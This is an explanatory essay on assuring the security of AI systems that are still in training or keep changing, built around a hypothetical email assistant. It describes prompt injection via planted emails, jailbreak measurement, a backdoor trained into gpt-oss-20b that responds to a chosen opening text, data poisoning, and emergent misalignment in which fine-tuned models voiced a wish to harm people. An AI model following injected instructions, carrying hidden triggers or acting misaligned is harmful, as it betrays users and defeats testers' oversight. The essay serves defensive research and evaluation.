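# Assuring the security of AI systems that are unfinished or keep changing

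## What security assurance means for a system that is not finished

Security assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system resists specified attackers under stated conditions. *Security Assurance*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines the term both as a measure of confidence that a system's features, procedures and architecture enforce its security policy, and as the grounds for that confidence. A 2010 NATO guide, quoted in SEBoK's *System Assurance (glossary)*, has a stricter definition, which requires justified confidence that a system is free of exploitable vulnerabilities, whenever in its life they were introduced. Nobody can show that for a large AI system, so the opening definition, which covers only specified attackers and conditions, is more useful.

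Security assurance is difficult for AI systems because developers rarely stop changing them. Developers test a language model partway through its training, before anyone has connected it to a product. Later they retrain it, attach tools, reword its instructions and replace the software that runs it, often after the public has started using it. Each security test covers one version of the model with one set of tools, instructions and supporting software, so developers need to work out how much of the result still holds for the system that people use. *AI Security Assurance* (Shukla, Wen and Katt, 2025) defines assurance as requiring confidence in an AI system "throughout its lifecycle".

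### An email assistant and the attacks on it

An email assistant for office workers might be built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. The model does the reading and writing, following standing instructions from the developer called the system prompt. An input filter screens incoming text for signs of attack before it reaches the model. The assistant searches a document store of old emails and files when a request calls for them, keeps notes between sessions in a memory, and uses a tool to send mail from the user's account. Permissions determine which mailboxes and recipients it has access to, and serving software runs the model on a provider's machines. The assistant's configuration is the exact combination of model weights (the numbers that training adjusts), prompts, filters, tools, data, permissions and serving software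 that runs together.

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) tested a design close to this one in *LLMail-Inject*. They built a simulated email assistant with a searchable mailbox, a tool for sending mail and several defences, and offered prizes to members of the public who could make it send a message its user had not asked for. Over two phases, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts.

The assistant's safeguards are the measures that prevent or limit harmful behaviour. They include the input filter, the permission checks, and refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets the model to do something its safeguards should prevent, as when an employee persuades the assistant to write a fraudulent letter. In a prompt injection, the attacker can be someone who never uses the assistant. For example, a stranger sends the user an email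 containing hidden instructions, and the model follows them when the user asks for a summary of the day's mail. Because the assistant acts with the user's authority, it can then forward secrets or delete files.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in the model to appear only under a chosen condition. The assistant might work normally for months, then copy out a mailbox when a particular phrase appears in a subject line. Tests that don't include the phrase won't reveal the backdoor.

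Testers usually summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed. This rate means little unless they state what counts as an attempt and a success. In the email challenge, a submission succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the attacker's email, the defence failed to detect it and the model called the mail tool with the right contents. About 29,000 distinct prompts got the model to call the tool, but only about 3,000 of them also escaped detection. The same attacks therefore give very different success rates for the model alone and for the whole assistant.

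Allowing more tries also raises an attack's measured success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) critiques a published comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own jailbreak method and 0.31 for a rival. Huang's method generated 392 responses per harmful request, from which an automatic scorer picked the most promising for judgement, while the rival generated only one. If a single try works with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent tries works with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, that probability is 0.98, even though neither the attack nor the model has changed.

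### What testing leaves out

Suppose testers send the assistant 300 malicious emails and every attack fails. To turn that test result into assurance, a developer also has to know which attackers the emails represented, which configuration was tested, who could have altered the model since, and whether anyone would notice a kind of attack the testers had not thought of. Shukla and colleagues list testing as one of four assurance methods, along with checking the system against its security requirements, modelling threats and risks, and auditing. Their framework is conceptual, and they leave trying it on real systems to later work.

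Google's *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande, 2025) gives a more practical account. It compares security assurance to quality assurance in a factory, which inspects both the products and the processes that make them. Four teams share the work at Google. Vulnerability management scans storage, code and training systems for known weaknesses. Detection and response finds and contains attacks that have already got past the controls. Threat intelligence studies who the attackers are and how they work. The red team uses people or programs to attack the company's own systems. The teams use one another's findings. For example, intelligence about a real group's techniques becomes a red-team exercise, and the weaknesses found in the exercise become the basis for an automatic check. Remediation, the essential last step, fixes the faults that the teams find.

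Grzelak and colleagues point out that a change to an AI system's training data can matter as much as a change to its code. Code goes through mandatory review and unit tests, but a dataset may hold billions of items that no one reads. An attacker could therefore slip malicious material into the training set to influence the finished model, which is known as data poisoning. Grzelak and colleagues' remedies include an inventory of datasets, tight control over who can edit them, and tamper-evident records of where each came from. This is a company's description of its own practice, without measurements of how well it works.

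RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* sorts security controls into 15 families and assigns each to one or more of four phases: design, develop, deploy and operate. Eleven families appear in all four phases, including access control, data provenance, the integrity of model files, supply-chain security, logging, incident response, and evaluation with red-teaming. Output monitoring and secure deployment processes begin in development, and runtime monitoring begins at deployment. The family that covers decommissioning and lifecycle documentation appears at design and again in operation. So a developer who expects monitoring to catch what tests missed in a half-trained model is relying on a control that may not exist yet.

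Failed tests need to be interpreted as carefully as passed ones. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a mathematical treatment of attack and repair, distinguishes test findings from claims about the defence. A detector can raise an alarm when there is no vulnerability, and an update that developers call a repair may not remove the vulnerability. Even a complete record of past repairs does not show whether later updates undid them.

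### From the tested system to the running one

The assistant can be unfinished in several ways when testers receive it. They may have a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training. They may have a model that is fully trained except for refusal training, so if it helps with a crime, that is little evidence of how the product will behave. Or they may have an agent, which is a model that acts through tools, but with the tools missing, so the model can output that it has sent a message when none was sent. Parts that are present can also change later.

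| Part of the assistant | Unfinished form at the time of a test | Possible change after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Mid-training checkpoint, or no refusal training | Further training, compression, a provider's update |
| System prompt | Placeholder text | New wording or new rules |
| Input filter | Absent or switched off | New threshold, retrained classifier |
| Document store | Invented emails | Real mail, with new items every hour |
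| Memory | Empty | Months of notes, some drawn from strangers' emails |
| Mail tool and permissions | A dummy that sends nothing | Real sending, more recipients, additional tools |
| Serving software | A laboratory set-up | New hardware, settings or routing |

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, treats a test result as valid only for the set-up tested, in the circumstances of the test and for the time it covered. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) likewise treats any change of model, prompt or serving as a new configuration. Developers could not follow such rules to the letter for the email assistant, because its document store changes with every message that arrives and they cannot repeat a security evaluation each time. They have to use evidence about the system they tested (version A in configuration X) to support a claim about the one that is running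 (version B in configuration Y).

Some developers set out such reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists retraining, data refreshes and new tools among the changes that can invalidate this evidence.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes every empirical result by five fields: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period. A result can carry over to a new claim only if all five match, or if separate evidence covers each difference. For the 300 emails, the object tested may have been a checkpoint, while the claim is about the finished assistant. The testers' emails may all have been in English, and the filter may have been off. The test may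 have recorded suspicious replies, while the claim is about mail actually sent. The test may also date from March and the claim from July. Reynolds adds that even if every field matches, the assumptions behind the result must also hold for the new claim, and the claim inherits the result's uncertainty.

A model that resists one set of attacks can be much more vulnerable to another. Abdelnabi and colleagues tried the attacks from their challenge on Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection. Fewer than 5% of attacks had succeeded against it on earlier benchmarks, but 32% of the new attacks succeeded. The earlier figure was a poor guide because those benchmarks used small sets of attacks written from templates, while people competing for prizes wrote the new ones.

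Two things can make the inference from A in X to B in Y invalid, and one is change over time. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, observe that a claim about a model on a provider's servers contains two assertions: that some configuration showed a certain property, and that people who use the same model name now reach that configuration. The second can become false while the first stays true. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually flattering and agreeable, and the company withdrew it within four days. The model's name never changed, so researchers who had tested it days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

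Ristea and Mavroudis also measured how consistently such names refer to the same set-up. From March to May 2026 they sent the same request to six OpenAI model names and collected 69,600 responses, each with a label that OpenAI attaches to identify the system that produced it. Even the most stable name, a dated snapshot that users treat as fixed, returned 37 different labels, and the most common label appeared on only 18.8% of its responses. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the label encodes. The result is good evidence that something in the serving set-up kept changing, but only weak evidence about whether the model's behaviour changed too.

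The inference can also fail when parts are combined, even if nothing changes over time. Sellers of legal research tools advertised them as free of invented citations because the tools drew on trusted databases. Reynolds recounts that when Magesh and colleagues tested two of the products, they found invented or false material in more than 17% of queries. The sellers had inferred a property of the whole tool from a property of one component, with no observations of the whole. Similarly, good results for the assistant's model and its filter separately don't establish that the two are secure together. In practice, this problem overlaps with that of change over time, since an update to the filter changes which emails reach the model.

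### Certifying a fixed product, and why learned behaviour is harder

Security evaluators faced the problem of changing products long before language models. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating information technology, evaluators examine a product against a written statement of its security properties, the Security Target, and an authority issues a certificate. The CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?* explains that the certificate no longer applies if the product moves even from version 1.0 to 1.0.1.

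A full evaluation for every patch would be wasteful, so the scheme has rules for carrying assurance forward. Under CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), the developer analyses the effect of each change and reports it to the authority. If the authority judges the effect minor, it adds the new version to the existing certificate. A major effect requires re-evaluation, which reuses as much of the old evidence as possible. A separate procedure covers products that have not changed while attackers have learned new methods. Assurance against attacks discovered since the original certificate requires fresh analysis; the authority's acceptance of a minor change does not provide it.

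Much of this would suit the email assistant, especially the last point, but it is hard to judge which changes are minor. An engineer who patches a conventional program can usually trace which functions the patch touches and which security properties depend on them. Further training can alter weights throughout a model, and there is no list of edited lines to show which behaviours changed. The engineer also has no complete specification to check the model against. A firewall's specification can list the connections it should allow, but no one can write down every email the assistant might receive and the right response to each. Grzelak and colleagues conclude that success on a sample of inputs cannot rule out bad behaviour on a different input that an attacker has crafted. A model may also respond differently when given the same input twice.

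Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, writing from the consultancy Thoughtworks, conclude that testers of AI systems should try to reduce uncertainty rather than prove correctness. They recommend that testers narrow the range of likely behaviours, set limits beyond which nobody should deploy the system, and gather evidence over time, because a provider can update a model without notice after it has passed its tests. They slightly overstate the contrast with ordinary software, since a passing test suite has never proved a conventional program correct on inputs outside the suite. But engineers can read a conventional program's code, which often lets them reason from the inputs they tested to those they did not. They mostly cannot do this with a language model.

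Reducing uncertainty has a precise meaning in simple cases. If the 300 attacks on the assistant were independent draws from one population, and all failed, then with 95% confidence the true success rate in that population is below about 1%. But if the rate were just under 1% and an attacker made 392 independent tries, at least one would almost always succeed. The bound also does not apply to an attacker who invents a method outside that population.

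Proof is still useful, because parts of the assistant are conventional software. Grzelak and colleagues recommend deterministic layers around the model: filters on structured input and output that developers can check with ordinary unit tests, a short list of permitted tools, and a sandbox (a closed environment that limits what the model's actions can reach). A working permission check that blocks all mail to addresses outside the company does so whichever version of the model is in use. A developer can establish that one property to a high standard and keep it through many updates, as long as nobody changes the check or gives the assistant another way to send mail.

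## Testing a model while it is still being trained

Developers test a model during training partly because it can become dangerous before anyone releases it. A thief could copy the weights of a half-trained model that is already good at finding software flaws, and the developer's own staff may start using it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve AI developers, eight of which set conditions for halting development if a model gains dangerous abilities before its developer has adequate protections. A developer can apply those conditions only by testing checkpoints. These tests measure what a model could do for an attacker better than they predict how well the finished model will resist attacks.

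### Pretraining

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The resulting base model has much of the finished model's knowledge, but it continues text rather than answering requests. If testers gave the email assistant's base model a message with hidden instructions and asked for a summary, it might write another email. That would not be evidence that the finished assistant will resist prompt injection. Similarly, if the base model failed to write attack code, that would not show that it lacks the knowledge to do so.

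Testers can partly avoid this problem by giving the model the start of a text and judging how the model continues it. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) used 240 unfinished sentences so that the same test would work on models with and without instruction tuning. Testers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to check whether the model represents harmful and harmless text differently.

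Some internal features settle early in training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) examines 25 saved states (checkpoints) of the open model OLMo-3 from pretraining and later training. It compares the internal directions that represent moral content at each checkpoint with those in the fully pretrained model, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was already 0.869 after 1,000 training steps and reached 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Instruction tuning then lowered it to 0.757, where it stayed. The direction that controls refusal in the finished model, by contrast, had a similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest forerunner in pretraining.

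In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), an OLMo base checkpoint refused few of 60 harmful requests, while every checkpoint from instruction tuning onwards refused nearly all of them. Testers therefore can't measure the strength of a refusal mechanism before training has built it, even though a probe may show early on that the model can tell harmful text from harmless text.

### When to add safety material

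Developers can also put safety material into pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested whether it matters when this material is introduced. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters (weights) on 600 billion tokens each. They introduced the safety material at the start, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%, and trained another model only on safe text throughout. The material included harmful passages rewritten to explain their dangers, and harmful requests paired with refusals. In one set of models, they also tagged harmful passages with a special marker.

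Sam and colleagues tested the models straight after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included safety examples, and after further fine-tuning on harmless school mathematics. They gave the base models the openings of harmful requests to continue, and tested the later versions with requests from four public benchmarks. They also used GCG, an automatic attack that searches for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes a particular model comply.

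They ran each test with ordinary sampling of the model's output. For models that had seen the markers, they also ran it with SafeBeam, a method that drafts ten continuations at once and repeatedly discards the half most likely to lead to the harm marker.

| Test | Safest time to start, ordinary sampling | Safest time to start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
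| After mathematics fine-tuning | 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | No noticeable difference | 20% or 60% |

Sam and colleagues plot the attack success rates without stating exact values, so the table gives only the best starting times. They conclude that earlier interventions generally make models more robust, but in their results the best starting time depends on the test and the sampling method. The results still support adding safety material at some point, because the model trained only on safe text was the least safe base model.

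The rankings after pretraining matched those after instruction tuning, which is encouraging for learning from base models. But under SafeBeam, the rankings did not predict how well the models resisted the GCG attack. Models trained on tagged material from the start had done best on ordinary harmful requests, and probes separated harmful from harmless text most cleanly in them, but they resisted GCG less well than models given the material later.

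Two features of the experiment make the effect of timing uncertain. In the January version of their paper, Sam and colleagues acknowledge that some models were trained on more safety material in total than others, so timing and quantity changed together. They also averaged their results over five rounds of sampling, which does not measure how much the results would differ if they repeated the pretraining. Repeating it would have been expensive, because each variant took 32 specialised processors about a week.

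*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compares introducing alignment material from the first token with introducing it in midtraining, a late phase before instruction tuning. Midtraining was enough to make models robust to typical jailbreaks. The advantage of starting at the first token grew with the pretraining budget on harder tests of the model's values, but not on jailbreaks. Small pilot runs may therefore predict some effects of pretraining data fairly well but understate others.

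### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of requests and good answers. Once the model can answer requests, testers can measure how often it refuses harmful ones and try jailbreaks and prompt injections in the form that users and third parties will send them. At this stage, developers still intend to change the model.

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested whether two models that behave alike while still in training will continue to do so. They made six copies of an early checkpoint of a one-billion-parameter OLMo model and trained each on 500 million more tokens from a different source, such as ordinary web text, mathematics or safety text. All six copies then received the same instruction tuning and scored within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability.

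Lu and colleagues then gave each copy the same preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. They defined refusal erosion as the refusal rate before this stage minus the rate after it. Across three benchmarks, the refusal rate fell by an average of 32.2 percentage points for the copy trained on web text and 24.0 for the copy trained on safety text. On the benchmark with the largest gap, the rates fell by 51.9 and 35.7 points. The safety text reduced erosion only if it came last in pretraining.

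A developer who compared these models after instruction tuning would have had no reason to prefer either. Lu and colleagues recommend reporting a checkpoint's most recent training data along with its scores. The effect they found almost disappeared when the added text was only a few hundredths of a percent of the earlier training data, so it may be small in commercial models, which train on trillions of tokens. Their tests used plain harmful requests, so the results do not show how resistance to jailbreaks changed.

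### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Security tests at this stage can catch bad behaviors that the scoring encourages. The tests need to be frequent because these behaviors can appear and then seem to disappear.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to answer harmful requests that came with a chosen opening text. Training ran for 150 steps, and the model was tested every 10 steps on 313 harmful requests, with and without the opening. Before training, it gave no harmful answers. Midway through, it answered up to a third of the requests even without the opening. By the end, it answered fewer than 1% without the opening and 96% with it.

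The final model therefore had a backdoor that ordinary requests would almost never reveal. Testers with the midway checkpoint would have noticed a problem, but the checkpoint's failure rate would have poorly predicted how the final model behaved on ordinary requests. This was a single run with a planted fault, so it doesn't show how often such faults arise by accident. Developers still have reason to investigate a failure that disappears during training before they treat it as fixed.

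### Safety training

Safety training includes refusal training and practice at resisting manipulation. Some developers do it last, while others mix safety examples into the earlier stages. Once this training is complete, a jailbreak test can measure the model's own safeguards, but not the input filter or permission checks that the email assistant will also have.

Developers often repeat training with small changes, so they need to know whether old jailbreak results still apply. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, built 150 one-billion-parameter models to find out. They started with 75 base models, three from separate pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They safety-trained two copies of each base model, changing only the order of the examples. Then they collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak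 prompts and compared how often each prompt avoided a refusal.

Two models built on the same base model were vulnerable to nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 between their non-refusal rates. For models from separate pretraining runs, the correlation was 0.811 when the data was the same and only slightly lower, 0.779, when it was different. Even repeating a run with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order gave a correlation of only 0.844, because tiny variations in the hardware's calculations changed how training progressed.

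Despite a correlation of 0.811, the most effective attack often differed between models. The best of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that shared a base model and in 27% of pairs from separate training runs on the same data. A developer who restarts pretraining should therefore repeat the search for jailbreaks, even if the data has not changed.

Small pilot runs can also mislead a developer who is choosing between sets of pretraining data. When Chang and colleagues compared two data collections using one model from each, the collection that was more vulnerable overall produced the less vulnerable model in 23.4% of comparisons. Averaging over three pretraining runs made the estimates considerably more precise.

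Reordering the examples is a much smaller change than adding new safety data or using a new training method, so the correlation of 0.984 probably overstates how well results hold after an ordinary revision. The automatic judge also missed many refusals, and its average non-refusal rate of 0.528 fell to 0.278 after a check against human labels. The difference between shared and separate pretraining runs remained when people did the labelling.

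Chang and colleagues used only the final checkpoint of each pretraining run. To test early checkpoints directly, researchers would attack a series of them from one run, finish training the model, and check whether the early results predicted its robustness. A brief literature search found no such test. The experiment by Lu and colleagues comes closest, and it gives reason to doubt that early results are predictive, because equal refusal rates at one stage were followed by unequal rates at the next. Until someone runs a direct test, a good result on a jailbreak test of an early checkpoint is weak evidence about the finished model.

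### Choosing a safe checkpoint

If a harmful behaviour appears late in training, a developer can keep an earlier checkpoint instead of the last one. Schreiber and Goldstein studied this approach for emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers had previously found that GPT-4o, after learning to write insecure code, sometimes expressed a wish to harm people.

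Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, saving about eight checkpoints over some 40 steps. At each checkpoint, both copies completed the 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another model scored the completions. The researchers then chose the latest checkpoint at which the insecure-code copy did not score significantly worse than the secure-code copy (p ≥ 0.05).

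They then measured how much of the task the model had learned by that point:

task progress = (initial score − checkpoint score) / (initial score − final score) × 100%

The score measures how secure the model's code is, so it falls as the model learns the bad habit. Misalignment appeared in seven training runs, across five of the open models. The chosen checkpoints in these runs kept an average of 93% of the task learning (range 75% to 100%). In one run of the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, stopping at step 8 kept 93.3%.

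The rule worked much less well when the researchers trained models to give reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned early in training. On average, the latest safe checkpoints came after only 38.6% of the improvement in training loss (the error that training reduces), and one model had no safe checkpoint. Reckless medical advice is close to the harmful behaviour that the sentences test for, so the models could hardly learn the task without failing the test.

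The rule is also statistically weak, because failing to find a significant difference does not show that two models are equally safe. A smaller or noisier test would find fewer differences and so pass more checkpoints. A better rule for security assurance would set the largest acceptable difference in advance and require evidence that the true difference is below it.

A checkpoint that passes under ordinary conditions may still fail under attack. Schreiber and Goldstein gave two early-stopped models system prompts that encouraged bad behaviour. On the three most relevant prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained version and 21–27% for the version trained on secure code. Stopping early had mostly hidden this model's misalignment. It worked better for DeepSeek-V3.1. Under a prompt that told the model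 to be evil, stopping early reduced misaligned answers from 74% to 45%, not far above the 36% for the secure-code version.

Schreiber and Goldstein report that OpenAI's fine-tuning service returned only the final model, so its users could not apply the method to GPT-4o. The researchers tried to create their own checkpoints by splitting the training data and fine-tuning in instalments, but small instalments produced no measurable change, and large ones skipped past the point where misalignment began. They settled for lowering the learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

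### Drawing out a model's full ability

Schreiber and Goldstein's rule concerns how a model tends to behave, but developers also need to know the most it could do for a determined attacker. Testers draw out that ability, a process called elicitation, by writing better prompts, supplying tools such as a web browser or a place to run code, allowing more computing time per answer, and fine-tuning the model on the task. Without elicitation, a low score may show only that the testers used the model badly. Testers are especially likely to underestimate checkpoints, which may not yet be able to follow instructions or call a tool.

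Refusals can also hide ability, because if a model declines to write an exploit, the test doesn't show whether it could have written one. Developers therefore test a variant with few or no refusals, either a checkpoint from before safety training or a copy fine-tuned to comply. METR reports that OpenAI's policy calls for a variant that hardly ever refuses on the relevant tests. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, since replaced, testers had to assume that attackers might find jailbreaks or steal the weights, and so had to test models without safety training.

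Suppose the refusal-free variant of the email assistant's model completes 40 of 100 hacking tasks, while the finished model completes 2 and refuses most of the others. The score of 40 estimates how many tasks an attacker could complete by defeating the refusals entirely, but it doesn't measure how hard they are to defeat. The variant would score 40 whether the assistant's safeguards were excellent or useless, so the developer can find out how good they are only by attacking the finished assistant.

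40 may be too low even as an estimate of the upper limit. OpenAI's policy treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. Fine-tuning away the refusals might also damage some of the skills testers want to measure.

### Test schedules and safety margins

Developers cannot run full elicitation on every checkpoint, so they use less demanding tests to decide when to run a thorough one. The policies that METR compares use several kinds of trigger.

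| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Anthropic (version 2.2, since replaced): a fourfold rise in effective compute, which also counts gains in efficiency | Gains that need little compute, such as better instruction following |
| Elapsed time | Microsoft: at least every six months | Rapid gains between test dates |
| Capability | Magic: over 50% on a coding benchmark | Dangerous skills that the benchmark does not track |
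| Stage of development | Google DeepMind: possibly after a pretraining or post-training run | Gains in the middle of a long stage |

Some developers combine several triggers for testing. Naver aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. Anthropic's old policy also called for a new assessment after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, because the same weights become more dangerous as people learn to use them better. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets developers set trigger points for lighter tests by time, compute, development stage and other measures, but expects a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market.

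Because the model keeps improving between tests, a developer has to act before it reaches the danger level. If *D* is the danger level, *G* the most the model could improve before the next test, and *E* the most by which the current test could understate its ability, the developer should act at a threshold of

*T* = *D* − *G* − *E*.

For example, a developer might decide that a model able to solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks needs stronger protections. In earlier runs, each doubling of training compute added at most 6 solved tasks. The developer tests after every fourfold increase, which is two doublings, so *G* is 12. Better elicitation might add 8 tasks and chance variation might hide another 5, so *E* is 13. The threshold is 60 − 12 − 13 = 35 tasks.

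A checkpoint that solves 34 tasks can continue training, because its true ability should be at most 59 by the next test. One that solves 38 could reach 63, so the developer has to strengthen the protections first or test again sooner. Testing at every doubling would reduce *G* to 6 and raise the threshold to 41, which would let the second checkpoint continue. If the protections took a further doubling to build, the threshold would have to be 6 lower.

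The calculation relies on growth rates from earlier runs, which a new training method can make obsolete. Instruction tuning might add 20 tasks to the score with almost no extra compute, so a developer who schedules tests by compute should also test at the end of each training stage. There is no comparable margin for robustness, because refusal can weaken under further training, as in the experiment by Lu and colleagues, and nobody has established how much it could weaken between two tests.

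### Access for outside testers

Most evidence about checkpoints comes from small open models, because their developers publish the files that outsiders need. Lu and colleagues could start from an early OLMo checkpoint, and Chang and colleagues could compare pretraining runs that another project had released. Few academic groups could produce such material at a larger scale. Chang and colleagues cite ten 7-billion-parameter models that each took about 15,000 processor-hours to pretrain.

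Commercial developers have promised outsiders less at this stage. OpenAI's policy provides for independent testing when the company decides a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to summarise the role of outside evaluators when they deploy a new frontier model. Neither entitles outsiders to checkpoints from training. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend that fine-tuning services provide intermediate checkpoints and automatic warnings when a model's behaviour starts to change.

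Testing a single snapshot would often not be enough. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, the warning from the backdoored model came midway through training, so testers who received only the final weights would have missed it. Outside testers would need several snapshots, a record of what the model was trained on before each one, and permission to fine-tune copies not to refuse, so that they can measure the model's ability.

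## Testing a system when some of its parts are missing

A design flaw takes the least work to fix before developers build the rest of the system around it, so they have good reason to test early. They can review the design against a list of attackers, or run the model alone on a saved snapshot of an agent's work. They can also simulate missing tools and data, or assume the worst about a part, for example that an attacker controls everything the model outputs.

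Suppose the team building the email assistant has a trained model, a draft system prompt and a permission check that should allow mail only to colleagues. The mail tool, document store and memory do not exist yet. The team wants to know whether a stranger's email could make the finished assistant send out private information.

### Deciding what counts as a secure action

Emailing the sales figures to the finance director is fine if the user asked for it, but a breach if the instruction came from a stranger's email. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, March 2026) therefore evaluates each action in its context, which includes the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and their results, its memory, and the permissions that govern who may access what. The framework requires every action to satisfy four properties. These are defined for a running agent,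 but the information needed to check each one suggests how much testers could do before the email tool exists.

| Property | Meaning | What a check needs | What testers could check without the mail tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | The request is permissible, and the agent's actions as a whole still serve it | The request and the full sequence of actions and results | Refusal of forbidden requests; drift over several steps only with simulated tools |
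| Action alignment | Each individual action serves the request | The request, the proposed action and the steps before it | A call that the model proposes at a frozen moment |
| Source authorization | The agent takes instructions only from authenticated sources | Which input caused the action, and where that input came from | The effect of a planted instruction, by comparing runs with and without it |
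| Data isolation | Information flows only where permissions allow | The origin and destination of the data, and the permissions | The planned permissions and the permission check, but not real flows of data |

Source authorization needs care, because an agent often has good reason to follow outside text. A user who says "follow this recipe" wants the assistant to obey a website. Siu and colleagues allow for this by accepting an instruction from an unauthenticated source if the resulting action serves the user's request. With *T*, *A*, *S* and *D* for the four properties in the order of the table, their combined definition is roughly

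secure = *T* and *A* and (*S* or *A*) and *D*.

But the definition already requires *A*, so the bracket is always true when the rest holds, and source authorization adds nothing. In one of Siu and colleagues' examples, a recipe page tells a shopping agent which of the user's payment cards to use. They call this a violation because only the user should choose the card, yet they also say that the purchase serves the user's task, so it would pass under the combined definition. The email assistant could fail in the same way if it sent a colleague a reply that the user had requested but used a new address from a stranger's message. The team should record source authorization as a separate result.

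Siu and colleagues derived the properties from known attacks and do not claim that the four are sufficient. There is also no reliable way to trace which input caused a model's action. Testers are better placed to do this than the operators of a live system, because they know which text they planted.

### Reviewing the design

A design review needs a description of the planned system and a list of attackers, with the access and aims of each. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) sets out a procedure for deployed systems, and its early steps also suit unfinished ones. Testers name the outcomes the system must protect, identify the behaviour a model shapes, trace how an attacker could influence that behaviour, and define what counts as failure before they run any attack. A model error counts as a successful attack only if there is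 a stated attacker and a feasible route from that attacker to the harm.

The team could build the list from the categories in *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025). An attacker can address the model directly or reach it through uploaded documents, indexed files, memory entries, tool outputs or tool descriptions. The attacker may want to steal data, insert malicious content, manipulate a decision, disrupt the service, misuse a tool or obtain forbidden content. These six routes and six goals give 36 combinations, and the team can strike out those that the design makes impossible.

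For each remaining combination, the reviewers write down which control should stop the attack. In one combination, a stranger can send an email, the document store will index it, and the model, which can use the mail tool, will read it alongside the user's request. The permission check should block any message to an outside address, but the reviewers notice that no planned control would stop the assistant from sending one employee's private mail to another.

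A design review can show that a design has an attack route or lacks a control. A review that finds no route is much weaker evidence that none exists, because reviewers consider only the attackers they can think of. A review also can't show how often the model would follow a malicious instruction. The engineers may build something that differs from the diagram, such as a mail tool that can also create forwarding rules.

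### Running the model on a frozen moment

A language model retains nothing between calls, so the surrounding software sends it the whole context each time, including the system prompt, the conversation, the tool descriptions and any tool results. Testers can therefore write out the context for one moment in an agent's work, insert an attack and examine the model's next output. Bazinska and colleagues call this a threat snapshot. It consists of a description of the agent and its situation, the full context, the attacker's route and goal, a rule for inserting the attack, and a rule for scoring the output from 0 to 1.

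Such a test doesn't need a working mail tool, because the model receives only the tool's description. In one of the ten snapshots that Bazinska and colleagues built, a legal assistant reads a court filing that contains a prompt injection. The scoring rule compares the recipient and text of the email the model proposes with those the attacker wanted, and no email is sent.

Each snapshot came in three versions: one with a basic system prompt, one with a stronger prompt and sometimes additional harmless text, and one in which the same model also acted as a judge to catch attacks. Bazinska and colleagues turned the snapshots into a game and recruited 947 players, who submitted 194,331 distinct attacks against seven models. Of these attacks, 10,935 succeeded. The researchers reran the successful attacks on all seven models and kept the seven most effective for each version of each snapshot, 210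 in total.

The revised paper covers 34 models. Each version of a snapshot received all 21 attacks chosen for that agent, five times each, so a full test of one model produced 10 × 3 × 21 × 5 = 3,150 scored outputs. The model's vulnerability score is the average of those scores.

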